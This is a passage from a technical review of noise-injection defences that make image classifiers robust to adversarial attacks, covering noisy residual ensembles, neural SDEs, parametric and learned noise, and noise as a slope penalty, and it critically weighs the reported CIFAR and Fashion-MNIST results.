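$$u(\hat x, 0) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x(1)) \mid x(0) = \hat x\right], \qquad dx = \bar F(x,t)\,dt + \sigma\,dB$$

$B$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over a time $\Delta t$ is Gaussian with variance $\Delta t$. To estimate $u(\hat x,0)$, one releases many particles at $\hat x$, lets the current carry each of them while random kicks push it about, and averages the predictions at the end. The standard way to simulate such a path, the Euler–Maruyama method, takes the step

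$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, w_l) + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_l$$

with fresh Gaussian noise $\xi_l$ each time. This is a residual block followed by a noise layer.

The differential equation may not describe real networks well. It requires the corrections to shrink in proportion to $1/L$ as a network gets deeper, and the weights to vary smoothly from block to block. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (Cohen, Cont and colleagues, 2021) tested this on networks with up to about 10,000 layers. With tanh units, the trained weights varied smoothly but did not scale as the theory requires. With ReLU units, they fluctuated irregularly from layer to layer. A follow-up, *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), derives limiting equations that differ from the usual one.

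Fortunately, the smoothing argument doesn't need continuous time. Let $u_l(x)$ be the expected prediction for features $x$ entering block $l$, and let $s$ be the size of the noise. Then

$$u_l(x) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[u_{l+1}\left(x + F(x,w_l) + s\,\xi\right)\right]$$

holds exactly for a network of any depth. Each noisy block blurs the classifier that the later blocks form.

### From the formula to the ensemble

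The formula calls for noise of size $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}$ at each block, as Wang, Bao and Shi (2024), in *Convection-Diffusion Equation*, later spelled out. The 2019 ensemble uses a different scale:

$$\sigma_l = a\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x_l + F(x_l))}$$

The constant $a$ is tunable, and the square root is the spread of the activations at that block. The experiments use a value of 0.1, presumably for $a$, which would make the noise a tenth of the spread. Because the noise scales with the activations, a network can't make it negligible by enlarging them, as it could with noise of a fixed size.

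It also means that deeper networks receive more noise in total. ResNet20 has nine residual blocks and ResNet110 has 54. If the blocks passed noise on unchanged and the spread stayed constant, the accumulated noise would be about 0.3 times the spread in ResNet20 and 0.73 times in ResNet110. With the formula's scale, the total would not depend on depth.

An ensemble of $n$ noisy ResNet20s has $n$ separate sets of weights. One step of joint training goes as follows:

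1. Attack a batch of images with ten steps of PGD, at a limit of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255.
2. Run the attacked images through all $n$ networks, with noise in every block, and average the outputs.
3. Compute the loss of the averaged output and update all $n$ sets of weights.

The separate weights are the main difference from random self-ensembling, which averages one network over many noise draws. The Feynman–Kac formula fits random self-ensembling better than it fits this ensemble, because its expectation runs over random paths in a single current, which corresponds to a single set of weights. *Convection-Diffusion Equation* likewise describes the average as running over networks with shared parameters.

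The 2019 ensemble has $n$ different currents and samples one path from each, so it averages over both models and noise. Averaging over models may well help, but the formula gives no reason to expect that. It also uses more memory, since five ResNet20s have about 1.35 million weights and one has 0.27 million. Five samples give only a rough estimate of an expectation. If the five outputs varied independently, averaging them would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of only 2.2.

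### What the smoothness theorems prove

Wang and colleagues support the smoothing argument with two theorems about the solution of the diffusion equation. One comes from the classical theory of such equations. If the velocity is Lipschitz, $f$ is bounded and $\sigma \leq 1$, then for a small change $\delta$

$$|u(x+\delta,0) - u(x,0)| \leq C\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for some $\alpha > 0$. More noise gives a smaller bound, as one would hope. But $C$ depends on the number of dimensions and the speed of the current, and there is no estimate of either $C$ or $\alpha$ for a trained network. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is empty if $C$ is large.

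Their other theorem limits the slope:

$$\|\nabla u\|_\infty \leq e^{\gamma - \sigma^2}\left(\|f\|_\infty + \|\nabla f\|_\infty\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the current pulls nearby points apart. This looks as if noise reduces the slope exponentially, but the proof only works when $\gamma$ is at least $\sigma^2$, so the exponential factor is never below 1. Beyond that range the inequality is false. Suppose there is no current, so that $\gamma = 0$, and $f$ rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 100. Blurring it with $\sigma = 3$ leaves the slope in the middle at about 0.01, while the formula would allow only 0.00012.

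The block-by-block formula gives a simpler bound when the noise has a fixed size $s$. The blur at the first noisy block limits the slope of any class probability with respect to the features at that point to $0.4/s$. Multiplying this limit by the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the noise bounds the slope with respect to the image. Training does not directly control that constant, so this bound is not a usable guarantee either.

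All these bounds assume noise of a fixed size. In the real ensemble, the noise depends on the activations, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the noise somewhat. The bounds also apply to the exact expectation, while the defender uses only a handful of samples.

A follow-up with explicit constants shows how weak such guarantees can be. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *An axiomatized PDE model of deep neural networks*, studied a version in which the diffusion happens in a separate stage, next to the input. They proved that the prediction can't change within a Euclidean distance of

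$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d}}\,(p_A - p_B)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top two classes and $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072. Even with $\sigma = 1$ and complete confidence, the radius is only 0.013, compared with the limit of 0.5 that is common in tests.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The case for the method is therefore mostly experimental. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained all the networks below, then attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. The IFGSM attack used 20 steps.

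| CIFAR-10 network | Weights (millions) | Clean | FGSM | IFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 without noise | 0.27 | 75.11% | 50.89% | 46.03% |
| One noisy ResNet20 | 0.27 | 77.21% | 55.35% | 49.06% |
| Two noisy ResNet20s | 0.54 | 80.34% | 57.23% | 50.06% |
| Five noisy ResNet20s | 1.35 | 82.52% | 58.92% | 51.48% |
| ResNet44 without noise | 0.66 | 78.89% | 54.54% | 48.85% |
| One noisy ResNet44 | 0.66 | 82.03% | 57.80% | 51.83% |
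| Two noisy ResNet44s | 1.3 | 82.91% | 58.29% | 51.86% |
| ResNet110 without noise | 1.7 | 82.19% | 57.61% | 52.02% |
| Two noisy ResNet110s | 3.4 | 82.43% | 59.24% | 53.03% |

Replacing one ordinary ResNet20 with five noisy ones raised clean accuracy by 7.4 percentage points and accuracy under IFGSM by 5.5 points. Gains on both measures are unusual, since defences that improve robustness tend to reduce clean accuracy.

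Adding noise to a single network raised accuracy under the IFGSM attack by about 3 percentage points for both ResNet20 and ResNet44, without adding weights. Adding more noisy copies to the ensemble mostly improved accuracy on clean images. For ResNet44, the second copy raised accuracy under IFGSM by only 0.03 points, far less than the sampling error of about half a point on 10,000 test images.

I would not read much into the advantage of five copies over one, because a bigger network achieves about the same.

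One noisy ResNet44 did slightly better under the IFGSM attack than an ensemble of five noisy ResNet20s, which had twice as many weights in total. A ResNet110 without noise roughly matched the ensemble on both clean and attacked images.

Under the C&W attack, accuracy rose from 58.73% for the ordinary ResNet20 to 67.73% for the ensemble of five noisy ones. Both figures are higher than under IFGSM because the C&W attack was weak. Its 50 small steps could change each colour value by only about 4/255, half the limit for IFGSM.

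The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, but accuracy is lower. Five noisy ResNet20s raised clean accuracy from 46.02% to 51.72% and accuracy under IFGSM from 23.23% to 27.80%. Two noisy ResNet20s scored 50.68% and 26.25%, slightly ahead of a single ordinary ResNet44 at 50.38% and 25.81%.

Wang and colleagues' best model averaged two noisy ResNet110s with a much larger noisy network, WideResNet34-10, which they trained separately to save memory. The ensemble scored 85.62% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 57.94% under IFGSM, compared with 84.92% and 56.61% for TRADES, then the leading method. The noisy WideResNet alone matched TRADES under attack, with 56.60%, and beat it on clean images, with 86.19%.

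The 1.33-point lead is hard to attribute to noise, because the paper has no noise-free WideResNet trained in the same way. The lead was also gone by 2021, when a leaderboard in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* included an entry at 65.88%, which used extra training data and was tested against the stronger AutoAttack.

### What the controls rule out

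Averaging two networks can't account for the whole gain from a noisy ensemble. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained two ResNet20s jointly without noise. The pair scored 75.75% on clean images and 47.28% under IFGSM, compared with 80.34% and 50.06% for two noisy ResNet20s. Training the noise-free pair separately gave 74.96% and 47.86%. A single noisy ResNet20 also beat both noise-free pairs.

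Their conclusion that noise-free ensembles "cannot boost natural and robust accuracy much" is too strong, however. Their own noise-free pair of a ResNet20 and a ResNet44 reached 51.47% under IFGSM, 2.6 points above the ResNet44 alone and practically equal to five noisy ResNet20s. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 77.92%. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports a larger effect for a noise-free ensemble of adversarially trained wide networks, which had 49.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 43.9% for its most robust member. Averaging seems to help more when the members are large or differ in depth than when they are two identical small networks.

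Having more weights doesn't explain why the ensemble of two noisy ResNet20s does better. The ensemble has about 0.54 million weights, and Wang and colleagues compared it with a wider residual network that has 0.69 million. The wider network was less accurate than the ensemble both on clean images (78.37%) and under IFGSM (48.85%). Size could still explain the five-copy result, given how well the plain ResNet110 did.

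The attacks on the noisy networks controlled for gradient masking by averaging the gradient over five runs, so the gains don't come merely from an attacker following the gradient of a single noise draw. Five runs may still be too few. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) used 20 gradients per step and a more varied set of attacks, and lowered the five-copy ensemble's accuracy under attack from 51.48% to 45.56%.

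Wang and colleagues also attacked noisy ResNet20s given only ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 0% for one network, 0.02% for two and 0.03% for five. Noise of this size therefore doesn't protect against IFGSM by itself. Random self-ensembling withstands some attacks without adversarial training, but its noise is much larger.

This control is less informative about the adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training tends to make the average gradient smaller, and the same amount of noise can then obscure it more. Transfer attacks offer some reassurance that the gradients were still useful. The five-copy ensemble was 62.99% accurate on adversarial images made on an ordinary ResNet20 and 51.48% accurate under direct attack. When gradients are useful, the direct attack is expected to be the stronger of the two.

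The experiments don't test a single noisy ResNet20 averaged over five draws of the noise. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much of the gain from extra copies comes from averaging out the noise and how much from having different weights. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, raised another limitation, that the method only applies to residual architectures.

### Noisy networks as stochastic differential equations

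An equation that combines a smooth drift with random kicks, like the one in the Feynman–Kac formula, is a stochastic differential equation (SDE). Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*, made such an equation the main part of the network. A small network defines the drift $f$, a numerical solver follows the path, and the defender averages the predictions of several paths:

$$dh = f(h,t)\,dt + G(h,t)\,dB$$

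The function $G$ determines the kind of noise. For additive noise, $G$ doesn't depend on the features $h$. Multiplicative noise grows in proportion to the features, and a third variant imitates dropout by scaling the noise with the drift.

To study robustness, they follow the difference $\varepsilon$ between the features of a clean image and an attacked one, supposing that both receive the same noise draw. Additive noise then cancels out completely, and $\varepsilon$ evolves as if there were no noise. Their stability result therefore can't explain why additive noise would help. It covers multiplicative noise with $G = \sigma h$, where one random kick is common to all the features. If $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the drift, then almost surely

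$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\log\|\varepsilon_t\| \leq -\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2} - K\right)$$

When $\sigma^2 > 2K$, the difference eventually shrinks exponentially.

Their one-dimensional example shows both the appeal and the weakness of this result. The equation $dx = x\,dt + \sigma x\,dB$ has the solution

$$x_t = x_0 \exp\left(\left(1 - \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)t + \sigma B_t\right)$$

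(The preprint has $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma^2/2$.) Without noise, a difference grows to 2.7 times its original size by $t=1$. With $\sigma = 2.8$, the median path shrinks to about 5% of the original size. But the mean still grows by a factor of 2.7 for any $\sigma$, because a few paths become very large. Averaging the features over many draws would therefore undo the benefit, although averaging bounded probabilities is less affected by rare extremes.

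A more basic problem is that the result holds for initial differences of any size, so noise strong enough to guarantee stability would eventually erase the difference between an image of a cat and one of a ship too. Liu and colleagues recognise that too much noise would remove useful features. When they checked a trained network on a CIFAR-10 image, the difference between the clean and attacked features grew more slowly with dropout-style noise than without noise.

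In the paper's experiments, dropout-style noise raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.63% to 84.55% in a small network of 115,000 weights. It also raised accuracy on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C from 53.02% to 55.99%. On the equivalent test for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 9.88% to 9.44%. Multiplicative and dropout-style noise both improved accuracy under PGD compared with the noise-free equation. The conference version, *How Does Noise Help Robustness?* (2020), makes the same general claims.

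Noise may improve accuracy on clean images partly by substituting for data augmentation (random crops, flips and the like). *Stochasticity in Neural ODEs* (Oganesyan, Volokhova and Vetrov, 2020) compared networks with and without the noise term on CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, one noisy pass scored 86.0%, against 85.0% for the noise-free equation. With augmentation, the scores were 90.7% and 90.9%. The paper didn't test adversarial attacks, so its result doesn't bear on the robustness claims. It also doesn't explain the clean-image gains of the noisy residual ensembles, which Wang and colleagues trained with standard augmentation.

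*Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (2024) also reports that multiplicative noise improves robustness, but to random perturbations of the input, which are much easier to withstand than deliberate ones.

If smoothing is what matters, it can also be achieved without noise. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) describes a training penalty that makes nearby paths converge, and *A Tunable Despeckling Neural Network Stabilized via Diffusion Equation* (2024) builds a deterministic diffusion equation into an image-denoising network.

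*An axiomatized PDE model of deep neural networks* contains the most direct test of smoothing by itself. It trains a ResNet18 without adversarial examples but with a penalty for departing from the diffusion equation. The penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 17.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.18% to 88.54%. A stronger penalty gave 23.89% under attack and 80.33% on clean images. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which is considerably larger, scored 44.04% under AutoAttack and 87.14% on clean images. Diffusion improves robustness here, but falls well short of adversarial training.

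## Learned noise, whose size and shape are set by training

In random self-ensembling, the user picks one noise level for the input and another for all the inner layers. There is little reason to give every inner layer the same amount, because noise of 0.1 swamps a layer whose values typically vary by 0.05 but hardly affects one whose values vary by 5. But choosing a level for each layer by trial and error is impractical. With 20 layers and five candidate levels for each, there are about 95 trillion combinations, and testing each one takes a full training run.

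Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, proposed letting training choose the levels, using the same gradient descent that sets the weights.

### One coefficient per layer

Parametric noise injection (PNI) adds Gaussian noise to a tensor, which here means a block of numbers such as the weights of one layer or the features that come out of it. Each element $v_i$ becomes

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

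where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the elements of $v$, and $\alpha$ is a trainable coefficient that the whole layer shares. For example, if a layer's weights have a spread of 0.05 and $\alpha$ is at its starting value of 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0125. The noisy residual ensembles scale their noise in the same way, but with a coefficient that the user sets.

For a given noise draw, the chain rule gives the gradient for the coefficient:

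$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}\,\eta_i$$

The noise draw pushes the elements in a random direction, and the sum measures whether pushing them further that way would raise the loss. If so, gradient descent lowers $\alpha$.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses on clean images $x$ and attacked images $\hat x$:

$$L' = w_c\, L(x, y) + w_a\, L(\hat x, y)$$

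Both weights are 0.5 by default. The attacked images come from seven steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255.

### Why the noise tends to vanish

Rakin and colleagues trained ResNet-20 in three ways, with noise on the weights of all 20 layers:

| Training | Learned coefficients | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All between 0.001 and 0.009 | 92.11% | 14.08% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, no noise while generating attacks | One at 5.856, the rest at most 0.006 | 71.00% | 26.34% | 18.11% |
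| Adversarial, noise while generating attacks | First five layers 0.049 to 0.771, the rest at most 0.033 | 84.89% | 54.48% | 45.94% |

Ordinary training removed almost all the noise. The curvature argument from random self-ensembling explains why. Averaged over draws, the gradient for a smooth loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\right] = \alpha\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{tr}(H)]$$

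where $H$ now holds the second derivatives with respect to the noisy tensor. Whenever the average curvature is positive, gradient descent shrinks $\alpha$. A user who sets the noise by hand forces the network to reduce the curvature, but a network that controls its own noise has an easier option, which is to turn it off.

The published version of *Parametric Noise Injection* (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019) describes the result of adversarial training as an equilibrium. Too much noise hurts accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and too little has no effect. This explains why the coefficients stay moderate, but not what keeps them from shrinking.

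This is probably because PGD tunes an attack to the network whose gradients it uses. Randomly changing the weights afterwards tends to weaken the attack, so noise can lower the loss on attacked images even while raising it on clean ones.

This would also explain the failure in the second row. PGD tuned the training attacks to the noise-free network, so training could reduce the loss just by making the noisy network very different from it. One layer ended up with noise almost six times as large as the spread of its weights. Rakin and colleagues suspect that exploding gradients caused this. At test time the attacker used the noisy network's own gradients, which the training attacks had never used, and accuracy fell to 18.11%. When PGD includes the noise during training, extra noise brings a smaller benefit and the coefficients settle.

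If this explanation is right, the training objective has a weakness because it rewards noise for disrupting a seven-step attack, even if a better attack could still succeed.

### Results with the noise on and off

With plain adversarial training, the same ResNet-20 scored 83.84% on clean images and 39.14% under PGD, so PNI improved both. Rakin and colleagues found gains of 1.4 to 7.7 percentage points under PGD in all seven networks they tried.

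Most of the robustness gained from parametric noise injection (PNI) seems to depend on having noise at test time. Switching the noise off in the trained ResNet-20 reduced accuracy under PGD to 31.45%, well below plain adversarial training. The noise-free score was also below plain adversarial training in five of the other six networks. The exception was ResNet-56, which scored 41.6% without noise, compared with 40.1% for plain adversarial training. I think this counts against the claim that PNI works mainly by regularising the network, because a well-regularised network should stay robust without the noise.

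Rakin and colleagues concluded that the noise wasn't just misleading the attacker. Their main evidence is that accuracy stopped falling after about 40 PGD steps and remained higher than with plain adversarial training up to 100 steps. The C&W attack gave a less clear result. It needed an average Euclidean change of 2.63 to fool a ResNet-18 with PNI and 2.39 to fool one with plain adversarial training, but on a widened ResNet-20 both figures were 1.97.

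These comparisons don't show that learned noise is better than hand-set noise. PNI scored 49.1% under PGD and random self-ensembling scored 40%, but they were tested on different networks, and only PNI used adversarial training. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that training the feature noise of a self-ensembling network as PNI does usually made the noise too small and the network much less robust. It also disputes Rakin and colleagues' preference for weight noise over feature noise.

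### A distribution for every weight

*Adv-BNN*, the successor to random self-ensembling, learns much more than one coefficient per layer. It is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight in place of a single value. Liu and colleagues give each weight a Gaussian with its own trainable mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and draw

$$w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

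afresh for each forward pass. Training alternates between two steps. PGD first attacks the images, drawing new weights at each of its steps. The means and standard deviations then move to reduce

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(y_j \mid \hat x_j, w) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i\left[\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learned distributions are from a fixed Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s_0$. It grows without limit as any $\sigma_i$ approaches zero, so it keeps the noise from vanishing. But the user chooses both $s_0$ and the weight $\lambda$, so the amount of noise is still partly a manual choice.

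The 14-point advantage over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was smaller at other limits, with 68.7% against 58.3% at 0.015 and 18.6% against 10.3% at 0.07. On ImageNet-143, a 143-class subset of ImageNet, the scores at 0.01 were 39.3% against 23.0%. Clean accuracy was slightly lower on both datasets. Random weights without adversarial training gave no protection.

The method doubles the number of parameters and needs 10 to 20 passes per prediction, which He and colleagues consider a serious drawback. Liu and colleagues found little change in accuracy when they increased the attack from 20 steps to 1,000. However, a later re-test with a better-adapted attack cast doubt on the reported gain.

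### Forcing the noise to stay

In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) attribute PNI's limited gains to its shrinking coefficients. Their method gives every feature its own noise level $\theta$ and adds a reward for noise, $-\gamma\sqrt{\theta}/\tau$, to the loss. The reward favours increasing $\theta$ most strongly when $\theta$ is small, and it weakens as $\tau$ grows during training. A minimum value for $\theta$ also keeps the noise from vanishing.

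Training uses adversarial examples throughout. After 20 epochs without noise, it alternates between updating the weights and updating the noise levels, holding the other fixed. ResNet-20 reached 51.13% accuracy under seven-step PGD and 83.62% on clean data. ResNet-18 reached 56.06% under PGD, compared with 43.9% for plain adversarial training. Jeddi and colleagues also attacked their method with gradients averaged over 80 draws. Their method scored 53.34%, ahead of *Adv-BNN* at 51.19% and PNI at 48.65%.

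One of their controls suggests that learning from the data contributes little to this gain. In that control, only the reward term changed the noise levels, so the levels followed a schedule that didn't depend on the images. ResNet-20 still scored 50.23% under PGD, less than a point below the full method, though clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The full method's lead under PGD was larger on ResNet-18, at 2.7 points.

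Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, provide an even more direct comparison. They multiply the input of one convolution by random weights with trainable means and standard deviations, and keep the total of the standard deviations within bounds. The lower bound should make gradients from different draws dissimilar, and the upper bound should protect clean accuracy. These are their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

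| Standard deviations | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random weights | 81.84% | 56.70% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| Learned without bounds | 83.64% | 58.93% | 54.59% | 54.99% |
| Fixed at the lower bound | 82.62% | 65.18% | 67.75% | 72.03% |
| Learned within bounds | 83.69% | 66.49% | 69.48% | 73.56% |

Without bounds, most of the noise vanished again. Fixing the noise at the lower bound raised accuracy under PGD by 15.6 points over the baseline, and learning it within the bounds added another 1.7 points. On a wider network and on CIFAR-100, learning the noise level added 0.1 to 1.3 points. Nearly all the measured gain therefore came from having a lot of noise rather than from learning how much to use.

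Even that gain is doubtful, because the attacks rank in the wrong order. One-step FGSM did more damage than 20 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack, which should be the strongest, did the least. The attacker used one noise draw for the whole attack, and the defender then drew new noise. Ma and colleagues say this turns a white-box attack into something like a transfer attack, but a capable white-box attacker would average over many draws.

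### Noise with correlations

The methods so far draw each noise value independently. Correlated noise can shift many values at once, so it can be large in some directions and small in others. *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) extends PNI with correlated noise. It adds a few shared random numbers, usually five, to the independent noise, and training sets how strongly each one affects each weight.

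On ResNet-20, this raised accuracy under seven-step PGD from 46.11% to 48.84% in their own comparison with PNI, but lowered clean accuracy from 82.84% to 78.48%. On a wider network, the PGD gain was 2.4 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With many more attack steps, the ResNet-20's accuracy fell to about 33% and levelled off, which Zheltonozhskii and colleagues take as evidence of real robustness. But the 16-point drop also means that the seven-step attack missed many adversarial examples, so its results are weak evidence for an advantage of under three points.

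Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, drop adversarial training and derive the noise's shape from a bound. They add noise $z$ with covariance $\Sigma$ to the features just before the final layer. For two classes, the final score is $w^{\top}(f(x)+z)+b$, so its random part is Gaussian with variance $w^{\top}\Sigma w$. Suppose an attack can shift the noise-free score by at most $\Delta$. The probability of an error then rises by at most $\Delta$ times the peak of the Gaussian density:

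$$P(\text{error under attack}) - P(\text{error}) \leq \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

This bound depends only on the noise along $w$ and shrinks as that noise grows. The training loss therefore rewards a large $w^{\top}\Sigma w$ for each class and penalises the size of the weights and the covariance.

The bound is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the training works. It limits only the extra errors, and a classifier that guesses at random has none. The reward also leaves out $\Delta$. If the network doubles its features and the noise together, the reward grows but the bound stays the same.

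When each step of PGD averaged over 50 noise draws, a ResNet-18 scored 71.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.9% with independent noise and 3.9% with no noise. Clean accuracy was 93.2%. When the weights were frozen before the noise was learned, the PGD score was 41.6%, which supports the paper's claim that the weights and noise need to adapt to each other.

Another test in the paper undermines these results. At the same limit of 8/255, the Square attack, which only queries the model, reduced accuracy to 49.0%, while PGD with 100 restarts left it at 71.2%. This is a standard symptom of gradient masking. Eustratiadis and colleagues say their defence passes the check for gradient masking, but they compare PGD with an attack that changes a few pixels, not with Square. Accuracy under PGD was also only two points higher at 1/255 than at 8/255, although the larger limit allows changes eight times as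 large.

*Enhancing DNN Adversarial Robustness via Dual Stochasticity and Geometric Normalization* (2025) adds learned noise to both the final features and the classifier's weights, then rescales both to unit length so that only the angle between them matters. The loss rewards larger noise through the logarithm of each standard deviation. The reported accuracy on ResNet-18 is 92.21% on clean inputs and 80.43% under 20-step PGD. Feature noise alone raised PGD accuracy from 2.3% to 75.2%.

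Averaging gradients over 80 draws lowered the full method's accuracy only to 78.32%, so a simple failure to average doesn't explain the result. But its accuracy under AutoAttack was 84.52%, four points higher than under PGD. As with random weight sampling, a stronger set of attacks should not lower accuracy less, so I would not accept the 80% figure without a better test.

### Noise shaped by the network's own responses

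The June 2026 study *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* draws on the brain, where neurons respond somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same image. Work on the mouse visual cortex had suggested that this variability is largest in directions that don't matter for the task. The study fits its noise to measured changes in an artificial network's own features when an image is altered, rather than to brain recordings.

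The main experiments use a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. The procedure is:

1. Train the network normally.
2. Run clean and altered versions of the training images through it, and record the difference in the features at one layer, usually the second convolution.
3. Compute the covariance of these differences, and rescale it to a chosen average variance.
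4. Freeze the network up to that layer, then retrain the later layers on clean images with Gaussian noise of that covariance.

The noise is largest in the directions where the alteration moves the features most, so the later layers learn to rely less on those directions. Training can't shrink the noise, because its covariance stays fixed while the weights change.

The study compares this correlated noise with two kinds of independent noise at the same average variance. One keeps the measured variance of each feature but drops the correlations, and the other gives every feature the same variance. Some of the accuracies, averaged over ten runs, are:

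| Alteration | Correlated | Independent, measured variances | Independent, equal variances | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 0.16 | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Square attack, limit 0.16 | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Partial obstruction | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

The full comparison covered four attacks and ten other alterations, and correlated noise was best for 13 of the 14. Its benefit was especially clear for blur and rotation, where independent noise did almost nothing. Here the query-only attack was weaker than PGD, as it should be.

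The advantage of correlated noise depended on the layer and the strength of the attack. With noise after the first convolution and an attack limit of 0.10, independent noise with measured variances scored 56% and correlated noise scored 49%. A smaller experiment with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 also favoured correlated noise, provided the noise's strength suited the attack.

Noise could defend against adversarial attacks even when its covariance didn't come from an attack. At a limit of 0.18, noise fitted to images with added Gaussian noise scored 33% under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, compared with 25% for noise fitted to AutoPGD examples. Blur, rotation and most other natural changes required a covariance from the same kind of change, so a defender would need to know in advance which kind to expect.

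Adversarial training still did better against attacks, with 74% under PGD at a limit of 0.1, compared with 57% for correlated noise.

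## Noisy feature mixing, which uses noise during training only

Most of the methods so far keep their noise at test time and seem to need it there. Parametric noise injection, for example, usually did worse than plain adversarial training when Rakin and colleagues switched the noise off. Noisy feature mixing uses noise only during training, to shape the network's weights. The user then removes the noise and keeps an ordinary network, which always gives the same answer for the same input and needs only one pass per prediction.

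A network that uses noise only during training is also easier to test. Its gradient for a given input is the same at every pass, so the attacker has no noise to average over and can use unmodified PGD. Gradient masking can still arise, but not from random draws.

### Noise as a penalty on slope

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1995 Christopher Bishop published a paper called *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Tikhonov regularization adds a penalty to the training loss that favours smooth functions over steep ones. To see the connection, take a network with one output $f(x)$, the loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each input value. The second-order expansion used for random self-ensembling then gives an average loss of about

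$$\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2 f(x))$$

The last term contains the error $f(x)-y$, so it nearly vanishes once the network fits the data, leaving a penalty on the slope of the output. One could compute that penalty and add it to the loss without drawing any noise.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended this to noise in the hidden layers. Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian at layer $k$, the table of slopes of the network's outputs with respect to the features at that layer, with $k=0$ for the input. If layer $k$ receives noise of standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the main part of the penalty for squared loss is

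$$R = \frac12\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\,\|J_k(x)\|_F^2$$

averaged over the training images. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared slopes.

A two-layer linear network shows how this penalty affects each layer. Let $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, and add noise with standard deviation 0.1 to both the input and the hidden value. The output's slope is 6 with respect to the input and 3 with respect to the hidden value, so the penalty is $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times (36 + 9) = 0.225$. Shrinking $w_2$ reduces both terms, whereas shrinking $w_1$ reduces only the first. This is why Camuto and colleagues find that the noise regularizes the layers near the output most heavily. They also describe the penalty in terms of frequency. The slope of $\sin(\omega x)$ reaches $\omega$, so the penalty grows with the square of the frequency.

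For cross-entropy, the penalty weights the slopes by the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. This penalty is never negative, but it still shrinks as the network becomes confident, so the overconfidence problem that affected the curvature argument remains.

The penalty explains much of the noise's effect, at least in small networks. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, it was larger than all the remaining terms together, both at the start and over the first 100 training steps. When Camuto and colleagues trained networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with the penalty in place of the noise, the test loss followed almost the same course as with real noise. This supports the view that the noise acts through the weights and can be removed after training. It is not evidence that these weights withstand attacks.

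### One training step

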